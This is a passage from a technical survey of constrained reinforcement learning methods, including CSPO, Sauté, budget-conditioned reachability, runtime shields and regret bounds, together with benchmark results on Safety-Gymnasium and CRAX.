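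The right values for all three strengths depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the multiplier must also be ten times larger to balance reward against cost, so the same settings adjust it ten times too weakly. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. On PointGoal1, this made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

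The settings still need careful tuning. Tomilin and colleagues varied them on CRAX's Goal task, with three seeds per setting. Lowering $K_P$ from 10 to 1 raised the final cost from 25.1 to 28.3.

### CSPO and recovery times

A proportional term with a fixed strength treats all violations of the same size alike, but some are harder to correct than others. A small change to the network's parameters alters cost a great deal in some regions and hardly at all in others. *CSPO* (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adjusts the correction for this sensitivity.

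They approximate the violation $g$ as a straight-line function of the parameters $\theta$ and look for the smallest change that would bring it to zero:

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g, \qquad \|\Delta\theta\| = \frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|}.$$

For a violation of 10, the step has length 2 where the gradient has length 5, and length 0.2 where the gradient has length 50. Correcting the whole violation at once would be risky with noisy estimates, so CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The multiplier that the policy effectively faces is

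$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max(0, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second part is a proportional term that weakens where cost is sensitive. It disappears within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

Belouadah and colleagues trained CSPO and eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. They measured time to safety, the number of epochs average cost takes to return to the budget after exceeding it. An epoch is 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes on the navigation tasks. Below, PPO-PID is PPO with the PID rule, and APPO is a 2023 method that adds a penalty based on the square of the violation.

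| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-PID | PPO-Lag | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 | 35.7 |

CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks and APPO on the other three (Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah). Like CSPO, APPO responds to the present violation, but it does not adjust for sensitivity. On PointGoal, APPO recovered three epochs sooner than PPO-Lag, and CSPO recovered four epochs sooner, which suggests that most of CSPO's gain there comes from responding to the present violation rather than from adjusting for sensitivity.

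Even with the best time to safety on PointGoal, the robot stays over budget for about 60 episodes at a time. Time to safety also doesn't measure how often violations happen or how large they are. On PointButton, CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lag (3.7 epochs against 5.1) but had more violations (104 against 83).

CSPO's theory shows that an update reduces the violation when it is above a threshold, so small violations may persist. The threshold is higher for smaller $\alpha$. Belouadah and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.85$ for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. They warn that the method needs accurate estimates of the cost gradient, which are hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly.

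Their results for PPO-PID are mixed. On HalfCheetah, its return was 2,798, compared with 1,841 for PPO-Lag, and both were within budget. On PointGoal, its return was only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lag, and its cost was 25.1. Stooke and colleagues tuned their controller by hand, so unsuitable settings may explain the poor result on PointGoal.

### Other ways to control an update

Several methods try to predict the cost of a new policy before adopting it. They start from the cost of the current policy $\pi_k$ and add the expected effect of changing its actions:

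$$J_C(\pi') \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C(s, a)\big],$$

where the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ is how much more cost follows from action $a$ than from the current policy's usual behaviour in state $s$.

CPO looks for the update with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget. It searches only a trust region, a small neighbourhood of policies that act much like the current one. If no policy in the neighbourhood meets the budget, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

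CPO's prediction of a new policy's cost can be wrong because it uses the states that the old policy visited. A robot that turns earlier or drives faster soon reaches different ones. CPO also uses a linear approximation of the cost function, which misses any curvature. A smaller trust region reduces both errors but slows learning.

FOCOPS first solves for the ideal next policy without regard to what the network can represent:

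$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $A_R$ is the reward advantage, $\nu$ is a multiplier on cost, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves. Actions with high reward and low cost become more likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to match $\pi^*$, but the match is imperfect. In practice $\nu$ also changes gradually, so it can lag behind the policy like any other multiplier. The formula also assumes that the current policy is within budget.

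P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) subtracts a penalty of $\kappa$ times the predicted violation, but only when the prediction is over budget. If $\kappa$ is at least as large as the ideal multiplier, the best policy under this penalty is also the best under the constraint. A smaller $\kappa$ allows violations to continue, and a very large one magnifies errors in the estimates. In CRAX, $\kappa$ starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time when the learner is over budget, so it needs 49 increases in a row to reach 1.

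CRPO has no multiplier, so past violations don't build up and affect later updates. But it switches to reducing cost only when its estimated cost is over budget, and it depends heavily on that estimate.

All these methods estimate the current cost from a limited number of episodes. The clustered policy from the previous section has a true mean cost of 30. If the budget is 25 and the learner averages 20 episodes, the estimate will be 25 or less about 21% of the time. CRPO would then take a reward step with a policy that is already over budget. CPO would base its prediction on a cost estimate that is too low, and a Lagrangian method would lower its multiplier. More episodes per update would reduce the error, but each policy would stay in use longer before the learner corrected it.

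### The safety paradox

As a policy becomes safer, it has fewer violations to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this shortage undermines safety, which they call the safety paradox. The learner becomes less able to predict danger, its policy drifts back towards violations, and the cycle repeats.

They study a stricter problem than a cumulative budget, in which the agent must satisfy the constraint at every step. The learner estimates the danger of a state $x$ as

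$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, danger is 0.90 if the violation is always 10 steps away and 0.007 if it is 500 steps away. The learner could estimate $F$ by running the policy $K$ times from $x$ and averaging the results. The expected relative error of that estimate is then at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma_N}{\sqrt{K}} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma_N^2}{\gamma^{\mu_N}},$$

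where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N$. A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, which raises $\mu_N$. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, $\sigma_N$ also grows.

With 100 runs, a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 10, the upper limit on the error is about 3%. With a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 50, it is over 300%. Because these are only upper limits, the theorem does not prove that the actual error is large or that it grows.

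The proof is also narrower than the verbal argument. It assumes a fixed number of runs, each continuing until a violation, so the limit rises because the time to violation becomes less predictable, not because the learner has fewer violations in its data. The result about $\sigma_N$ covers only states from which both policies will eventually violate the constraint, and where each step brings them closer to a violation at least half the time. These conditions don't describe a nearly always safe policy well. Scarce violations plausibly make danger harder to learn, but the theorems support this only indirectly.

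The shortage of unsafe steps should matter less under a budget of 25. A learner that uses its whole budget has 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 500 in a batch of 20 episodes. But if very costly episodes make up only 1% of all episodes, a batch of 20 contains none of them 82% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose feasible dual policy iteration, which trains a second policy to violate the constraint on purpose. When more than 95% of recent states appear safe, this second policy collects half of the data. The learner reweights that data to reflect how likely the main policy was to produce it, and keeps the two policies similar so that the weights remain usable. They report the lowest violations among the methods they compared on Safety-Gymnasium, with competitive returns. Deliberate violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a machine that learns in the real world they could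 cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent.

### Results on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues ran five of the methods above on all eight CRAX tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each method's final policies had an average cost below 25. The last column shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and level each method had the highest reward among the safe methods.

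| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The five methods exceeded the budget 27 times, and in 20 cases the average cost was less than 2 above it. All four times PPO-PID exceeded the budget at level 2, its cost was between 25.2 and 26.5. A method that aims for exactly 25 will sometimes land slightly above it. CRPO's overshoots in Velocity were more serious, with costs of 29.0, 30.0 and 36.3 at the three levels.

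Some of the safe policies had learned very little. In level 3 of Lift, all five methods were safe, but their rewards were between 0 and 0.1. In level 3 of Goal, PPO-Lag was safe, with a reward of only 7.0 and a cost of 18.8, while FOCOPS had a reward of 63.6 and a cost of 26.6. A designer could reasonably prefer to use FOCOPS with a slightly tighter budget.

For PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS at level 1, Tomilin and colleagues also measured CumViol, the average excess during training as a fraction of the budget. P3O learned fastest. Its average reward during training, relative to the best final reward on each task, was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag and 0.48 for PPO-PID. It also had the highest CumViol on every task where the limit mattered, except Circle. The low starting value of $\kappa$ may be one reason for both results, since it lets P3O learn almost without a penalty at first.

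P3O finished training on Velocity with a cost of 19.3, well within budget, but its average excess during training was more than 25 per episode. The run lasted 500 million steps, with at most 2,000 per episode, so it had at least 250,000 episodes and a total excess of over 6 million. PPO-Lag and PPO-PID also exceeded the budget during training but finished within it. FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout but barely learned to move, with a reward of 228 against PPO-Lag's 2,443.

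PPO-PID violated the constraint less than PPO-Lag on every task where either violated it. This supports the claim by Stooke and colleagues that PID control reduces overshoot, with evidence from a different simulator and ten seeds.

### Why were costs on PointGoal1 so much higher?

In Tetteh and Fleming's study, four constrained learners finished PointGoal1 with mean costs of 47 to 55, about twice the budget. Two of them, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS, finished within 0.1 of the budget on CRAX's version of the task. Belouadah and colleagues trained both learners on Safety-Gymnasium's PointGoal for an intermediate time.

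| Study | Training steps | PPO-Lag | FOCOPS | CPO | PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming | 1 million | 55 | 52 | 19 | not tested |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 10 million | 22.0 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 25.1 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 500 million | 24.9 | 25.1 | not tested | 24.9 |

Training length probably explains much of the gap. A multiplier takes many updates to reach the right level. Belouadah and colleagues updated theirs once every 20,000 steps, which gives 500 updates in a full run of 10 million steps but would give only 50 in 1 million. CPO seems to be an exception because its cost was lowest after the shortest training, but at that point the robot rarely reached a goal. CPO's return was 2.9 after 1 million steps and 22.6 after 10 million.

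Short training runs can be enough to bring the cost near the budget on an easier task. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag for 2 million steps on a task where the four-legged Ant runs under a speed limit, once in CRAX and once in Safety-Gymnasium. In both simulators, the cost oscillated around the budget of 25 by the end of training. This task is easier than Goal because the robot can satisfy the speed limit by slowing down, without having to learn a way around hazards that move in every episode.

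The cost scales differ too. At level 1 of CRAX's Goal task, cost grows with depth inside a hazard, so a total cost of 25 can come from many more than 25 unsafe steps. Tomilin and colleagues also changed the layout and warn against comparing scores on their navigation tasks with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

Differences in how the studies measured cost add further uncertainty. Tetteh and Fleming tested final policies without random actions and averaged three or four runs. Belouadah and colleagues averaged the last 100 epochs of training over five runs, dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the results, which can hide a failed run. Training one implementation on PointGoal1 for 1, 10 and 100 million steps would show how much of the gap comes from training length, but none of the three studies did this.

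## Can the remaining budget be tracked and enforced within an episode?

A multiplier changes between rounds of training, not during an episode. In a standard constrained learner, the state describes the robot's motion and surroundings but omits the cost accumulated so far in the episode.

Suppose that in two episodes the robot reaches the same spot at step 600, with a hazard between it and the goal. It has used none of its budget of 25 in the first episode and 24 in the second. Driving through the hazard would keep it within budget in the first episode but not in the second. The policy receives the same input in both, so it selects actions in the same way, and its behavior has to be a compromise between the two cases. The toy problem by Yang, Jin and colleagues showed how much such a compromise can reduce return.

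### The Sauté balance

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add one number to the state, the share of the budget that remains. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) This balance starts at 1 and falls by each step's cost as a fraction of the budget:

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}.$$

The general formula also divides by a discount factor, which they set to 1 in their experiments. They then change the reward so that it depends on the balance:

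$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is a large penalty. With a budget of 25, an episode might go as follows:

| Step | Event so far | Total cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The episode starts | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | The robot has crossed a hazard in 10 steps | 10 | 0.6 |
| 400 | It has crossed another in 12 steps | 22 | 0.12 |
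| 700 | It has spent 3 steps in a third hazard | 25 | 0 |
| 701 | It has spent a fourth step there | 26 | −0.04 |

At step 700 the robot has used its whole budget but still earns the normal reward. From step 701 it receives a reward of $-n$ at every step until the episode ends, because costs are never negative and the remaining budget can't recover.

The method changes only the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is, so Sootla and colleagues could combine it with PPO, TRPO, SAC and two learners that plan with a model of the environment. They also trained policies on random starting budgets between 5 and 100, and these policies worked at budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

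### Almost-sure constraints

Sauté aims at a stricter limit than the one on expected cost. An almost-sure constraint requires an episode to stay within budget with probability one:

$$P\big(C(\tau) \le d\big) = 1.$$

Even a chance constraint that tolerates a violation in only one episode out of a million is weaker than an almost-sure constraint. Because costs are never negative, the almost-sure constraint is equivalent to keeping the remaining budget $z_t \ge 0$ at every step, so checking the budget at each step can replace a limit on the whole episode.

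If the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it with certainty, the best policy for the modified reward is also the best policy that satisfies the almost-sure constraint. An infinite penalty is useless for training, but with any finite penalty $n$, the modified problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose best policy needs only the current state and balance. As $n$ grows, the value of that policy approaches the value in the infinite case.

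A finite penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose going over budget brings a total penalty of 1,000. If a shortcut gains 5 in reward and exceeds the budget in 0.1% of episodes, its average penalty is 1, so the best policy takes it.

The theory also requires bounded rewards, a limited range of actions, and continuity, meaning that a small change in state, balance or action changes the likely next state and balance only slightly. Sootla and colleagues call these conditions mild, but a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard makes the balance jump too, so it's unclear whether the robot's hazards meet the continuity condition. If every policy has some chance of going over budget, the result for the infinite penalty doesn't apply.

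### Sauté in experiments

Sootla and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and tested policies on 100 episodes. In a task where a motor swings a pendulum upright, the Sauté versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO stayed within the budget of 30 in every test episode. The Lagrangian versions and CPO all exceeded it in some episodes. This is good evidence that the Sauté versions have a low violation rate, although a policy that breaks its budget in 3% of episodes would still show no violations in 100 episodes about 5% of the time.

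Average cost can be misleading even in a task without random events. On a double pendulum task, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO learned to perform well from some starting positions and to keep cost low from others. Their average cost was within budget, but the cost of individual episodes varied widely.

Removing the balance from the state while keeping the penalty made the double-pendulum policy leave much of its budget unused and perform worse, presumably because it always had to allow for the worst case. The change made little difference on the single pendulum. Every test episode there began near the same position, so the cost at each step varied little between episodes and the policy did not need the balance.

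In Safety Gym, Sauté TRPO exceeded its budget in only a few episodes, while Lagrangian TRPO and CPO did so regularly. In a few other episodes, Sauté TRPO gave up most of its reward to stay safe.

Sauté did much worse on CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues combined it with PPO and found that it kept average cost under 25 on 38% of tasks at level 1, 25% at level 2 and 12% at level 3. In total, it met this limit in six of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with three for unconstrained PPO and 23 for PPO-Lag. Limiting average cost is an easier test than the one Sauté is designed for. At level 1, Sauté passed in Reach and Pathway, though plain PPO also passed in Pathway. In the other level 1 tasks, Sauté behaved much like plain PPO.

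The difference may be partly due to how tight the budgets were. Sootla and colleagues set their Safety Gym budget at the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so the average already met the budget and the learner had to remove the variation around it. In CRAX's easiest Goal task, unconstrained PPO has an average cost of 100, four times the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming used a Sauté-style balance in the four budget-as-state runs of their PointGoal1 study. Each run used a different combination of budget and penalty, but none reduced the worst-decile cost to 25.

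### Why a visible balance may not be enough

One weakness of this penalty is that once the balance is negative, the robot receives $-n$ at every step, whether or not it adds more cost. Two episodes that go over budget at step 300 receive the same total penalty, even if one finishes with a cost of 26 and the other with 500. The modified reward therefore gives the robot no incentive to leave the hazard it is in. This may help explain why Tetteh and Fleming's worst episodes remained so costly, though they didn't test it.

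The total penalty also depends on when the robot overspends. A robot that goes over budget with 700 steps left receives about 700 penalties, compared with about ten if it has ten steps left. In tasks where a fall ends the episode, a robot that has overspent can improve its score by falling.

Early in training, the penalty may obscure the task reward. A robot whose cost builds up evenly to 100 over an episode exhausts a budget of 25 by step 250. For the remaining three quarters of the episode, its reward carries no information about reaching goals.

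The balance also leaves out costs that the robot has not yet incurred but can no longer avoid. Suppose the robot is in the middle of a wide hazard, six steps from the edge, with a remaining budget of three. Its balance is 0.12, which looks acceptable, but it will go over budget whatever it does. The learner's value network can in principle predict the coming penalty and keep the robot out of such places, but it has to learn this from episodes that went over budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Sauté offers no protection during that learning. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation*, schedules the budget during training to make learning more careful, but notes that some violations are unavoidable when costs are rare and unknown in advance.

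### Checking for a safe finish

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, try to rule out an action before it leads to overspending. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability, asks whether the remaining budget would be enough if the robot took the action and then behaved as safely as possible for the rest of the episode. Let $Q_C^*(s,a)$ be the lowest expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $b_t$ be the remaining budget. The permitted actions are

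$$\{a : Q_C^*(s_t, a) \le b_t\}.$$

When the robot has a remaining budget of three, it may not enter a hazard that takes at least six steps to cross, even though the first step inside costs only 1. The policy can maximise reward among the permitted actions. The estimate of $Q_C^*$ doesn't depend on that policy, so the method needs no multiplier.

If nothing in the environment is random, the obvious way to update the budget works:

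$$b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Brahmanage and Kumar divide by $\gamma$ because their constraint is on discounted cost. Every permitted action leads to a state with at least one permitted action, so the robot never runs out of options. They prove that the rule allows exactly the deterministic policies that meet the budget.

This rule can fail when costs are random. Suppose the robot has a remaining budget of 5 and is about to enter a corridor. Half the time the corridor is clear and adds no cost. Otherwise, the robot must incur a cost of 8 to get out. Ignoring discounting, $Q_C^*$ for entering is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4$, so the rule permits it. If the corridor is blocked, the robot needs 8 but has only 5 left, so the rule permits no action.

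For such cases they propose a soft update:

$$b_{t+1} = V_C^*(s_{t+1}) + \frac{b_t - Q_C^*(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $V_C^*(s)$ is the lowest expected future cost from state $s$. The robot carries forward the slack it had before entering, here $5 - 4 = 1$, and adds whatever the new state requires. Its budget becomes 1 if the corridor is clear and 9 if it is blocked. The robot always has a permitted action, and the two budgets average 5, so expected cost stays within the limit.

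But an unlucky robot's budget has now risen from 5 to 9. The guarantee for random environments is therefore the usual bound on expected cost, and individual episodes may exceed the original limit. Sauté would instead penalise the robot for going over 5, and a policy that met the almost-sure constraint would never enter the corridor.

Brahmanage and Kumar apply the method to offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data and never experiments in the environment:

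1. A network estimates $Q_C^*$ from the recorded costs, ignoring reward.
2. The program gives each recorded action a random budget that is at least its estimated $Q_C^*$.
3. An ordinary offline algorithm learns to maximise reward from these examples, with the budget as part of the state.

The policy is trained only on actions paired with budgets large enough for them, and it tends to stay close to its training data. An estimate of $Q_C^*$ that is too low would therefore train it to take actions that exceed the budget, and the policy doesn't compare each action with the budget as it runs.

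In a small grid world with a known solution, the method stayed within the limit and earned slightly less reward than the best possible policy when movements were random, a gap that closed as the randomness disappeared. On 38 standard offline tasks, with three seeds, three budgets and 20 test episodes for each result, average cost was within budget in every task. CAPS, which switches between policies to suit the budget, was the strongest of the other methods that were safe on average across each group of tasks. The table gives average scores on the benchmark's normalised reward scale and cost as a fraction of the budget.

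| Tasks | Reward, budget-conditioned | Cost | Reward, CAPS | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

The gain in reward is large only in MetaDrive. These averages may also include results far over budget. On PointButton1, cost averaged 0.79 of the budget with a spread of ±2.10. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one result must have been more than six times the budget, because costs can't be negative.

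Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a ship-steering policy on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. The ship incurred a cost of 1 whenever it came within 555 metres of another. In a simulation of the most congested fifth of the traffic, the policy's rate of close encounters was 26%, compared with 30% for the recorded captains, and its ship reached the destination in 88% of trials. CAPS had a lower rate of close encounters (23%) but reached the destination less often (73%). The other ships followed their recorded paths, so they couldn't react as real vessels would.

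### Budgets set after training

Some systems receive their budget only when they start work. For example, an advertising platform has to respect a different limit for each customer and can't train a new policy every time. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) handles this by planning. Its method, TREBI, trains a diffusion model on recorded episodes. This kind of model turns random noise into realistic examples in many small steps, and TREBI uses it to generate possible continuations of the current episode.

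As the program generates the plan, it steers it towards higher reward. If the plan's predicted cost is above the remaining budget, the program also steers it towards lower cost. The agent carries out the first action, subtracts the actual cost from the budget, and plans again at regular intervals. The budget is used only at this stage, so the operator can change it without retraining.

Lin and colleagues aim to keep every episode within budget, but their theory allows for errors in predicted cost. For an ideal version of the planner with budget $b$, it gives, with high probability,

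$$C(\tau) \le b + \sum_t \frac{\gamma^t K}{\sqrt{N(s_t, a_t)}},$$

where $K$ is a constant and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. Four times as much data halves the possible excess. In situations that the data rarely cover, the limit says little, and these may well be the dangerous ones.

A ten-day test of TREBI on a real advertising platform covered about 486 million bids from 29,660 advertisers. The constraint was a minimum return on each advertiser's spending, so the test measured budget control, not physical safety. TREBI is meant to satisfy the constraint every time, but it broke it in 14.69% of cases. An offline version of Sauté broke it in 21.49%, and a Lagrangian method, trained once for an average budget, in 22.94%. Tracking the budget and replanning therefore reduced violations by about a third compared with Sauté. TREBI also brought in 7.15%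 more in payments than the Lagrangian method.

### A cost limit for each step

The Constraint Projection Safety Shield, or CPSS, leaves the trained policy alone and checks its actions as it runs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps:

$$\tau_t = g_t \cdot \frac{d - C_t}{H - t + \epsilon},$$

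where $C_t$ is the cost so far, $H$ is the length of the episode and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action costs more than $\tau_t$, the shield carries out a safer fallback action instead.

With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025 per step. Suppose the robot has spent 19 by step 400. The limit is then

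$$\frac{25 - 19}{1{,}000 - 400} = 0.01,$$

or 0.005 if dense traffic sets $g_t$ to 0.5. If it had spent only 10, the limit before the traffic adjustment would still be 0.025.

A robot that obeys the step limits keeps its total cost within budget, because each step's limit is never more than the budget that remains. Tomashevskiy's proof of this result instead relies on the step limits adding up to no more than the budget. That condition fails for a cautious robot, because unused budget raises the later limits. For a robot that spends nothing, with $g_t = 1$, the limits add up to about 187.

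The experiments used four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic. Adding the shield to an ordinary trained policy reduced the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%.

| Task | Collision rate without shield | With CPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |

The gain was not uniform. In merging traffic at the highest level of change, the rates were 2.5% without the shield and 2.0% with it. The unshielded rate was 19.9% one level lower, which suggests that the estimates are noisy, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges the small number of seeds. He did not compare the shield with one that had a fixed limit, so the benefit may come from blocking dangerous actions in general rather than from tracking the budget. He reports collisions and distances between vehicles, but not whether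 total cost stayed within budget.

The shield needs the cost of each action before the robot takes it, and the number of steps remaining. The proof also assumes that every situation offers an action within the limit, which must have zero cost if the budget has run out. A car moving too fast to stop has no such action. Because the shield checks only one step ahead, it may permit the acceleration that leads to this situation, whereas budget-conditioned reachability would count the later cost. If the predicted costs are wrong, the shield tightens its limits only after the harm has happened and the real cost is known.

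Even with perfect information, dividing the budget evenly can make an agent far too cautious. An even division suits graded costs, such as closeness to other vehicles. But when a step inside a hazard costs 1 and every other step costs 0, a per-step limit of 0.025 blocks all hazards. If a robot has spent none of its budget of 25, the shield keeps it out of hazards for the first 976 steps. The limit then rises above 1, and the robot may stay inside a hazard for the last 24 steps, when a shortcut is least likely to be useful.

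## What can be guaranteed for every episode of learning?

Unlike the CPSS shield, most learners don't know what an action will cost until they take it, so they may go over budget while they learn. Theorists try to prove in advance how far over budget a learner can go. The weakest guarantees limit signed violation, which lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. Stronger guarantees limit positive violation, which allows no offsetting, and the strongest rule out any policy whose expected cost is over budget.

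Most of these proofs are for tabular problems, which have a finite number of states and actions, so the learner can count how often it has tried each action in each state. Controlling a simulated robot from continuous sensor readings is not a tabular problem.

### Regret and sublinear growth

Regret is the total reward a learner loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy that meets the budget. A learner that loses 2 in every episode never improves, and its regret, $2K$, grows linearly. If regret grows sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the number of episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Theorists describe total violation of the budget in the same way.

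Sublinear growth can still be very slow. The table covers the rates that appear in this section, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Growth of the total | Average after 10,000 episodes | Average after 1 million | Extra training that cuts the average to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K^{1/2}$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 times as many episodes |
| $K^{5/6}$ | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1 million times |
| $K^{6/7}$ | 0.27 | 0.14 | 10 million times |
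| $K^{0.93}$ | 0.52 | 0.38 | Over 100 trillion times |

The real bounds also contain constants that depend on the size of the problem, and these can be enormous.

### The question left open in 2020

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta) analyses four algorithms for tabular problems. Two, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, plan each episode by linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these probabilities, so standard software can find the best policy within budget.

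The true environment is unknown, so the planner uses optimistic estimates of it. This optimism leads the learner to try actions it has rarely taken, and the new data correct the estimates. Because the planner is optimistic about cost too, some of the policies it chooses will exceed the budget. Efroni and colleagues proved that positive violation grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors, as long as at least one policy meets the budget.

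With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, OptCMDP-bonus solves for about 500 unknowns and OptCMDP for about 10,000. Neither algorithm is practical for a robot with a neural-network policy.

The other two algorithms use a multiplier, as PPO-Lag does, and for these Efroni and colleagues could prove a $\sqrt{K}$ bound only on signed violation. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could have a sublinear bound on positive violation. This matters because many practical constrained learners are Lagrangian.

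A short calculation shows why signed violation is easier to bound. The multiplier keeps a running total of signed violations, scaled by the learning rate $\eta$, and the rule that it can't fall below zero only ever pushes it up. If it starts at zero, then after $K$ episodes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta}.$$

If the multiplier stays below some ceiling $\lambda_{\max}$ and the learning rate is $1/\sqrt{K}$, signed violation is at most $\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{K}$. A full proof must also account for estimation errors and show that the ceiling holds. To show the latter, theorists usually assume that there is a strictly feasible policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin. The calculation does not rule out large swings above and below the budget.

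Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, reduced the $\sqrt{K}$ bound on total violation to a constant. Their OptPess-PrimalDual algorithm sets its cost target below the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Over the whole run, these margins offset the learner's errors. The algorithm must be given an expected cost below the budget that some policy can achieve, but not the policy itself.

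Their "bounded constraint violation" still allows cancellation between episodes, because they add up the signed differences before replacing a negative total with zero.

### Why the average settles while the policy oscillates

In the earlier toy model of overshoot, the multiplier returns to its starting value after each cycle, so the amounts over and under budget must roughly cancel and the average cost must be about 25. Cost also returns to its starting value, so the average multiplier must be about 5, the value that holds cost steady. Both averages are right even though the learner spends half its time over budget.

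Older convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods therefore apply to a mixture policy. To run it, an operator stores every policy from training and picks one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy may be well over budget. In practice, people deploy the final policy, which could come from any point in the cycle. A last-iterate guarantee is a proof that the latest policy approaches the best safe one.

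### Damping the oscillation

Müller, Alatur and colleagues answered the open question in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). A 2023 method with the same lead author already had a sublinear bound on positive violation, but it needed much more computation. The new algorithm updates the policy and the multiplier once per episode, like an ordinary Lagrangian method, but adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

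$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\pi, \lambda) = \mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

The entropy term $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ rewards randomness and discourages extreme policies. The squared term makes the multiplier decay:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The effect of old violations on the multiplier now fades, which damps the oscillation as friction would. Adding terms to an optimisation problem to make it more stable is called regularisation.

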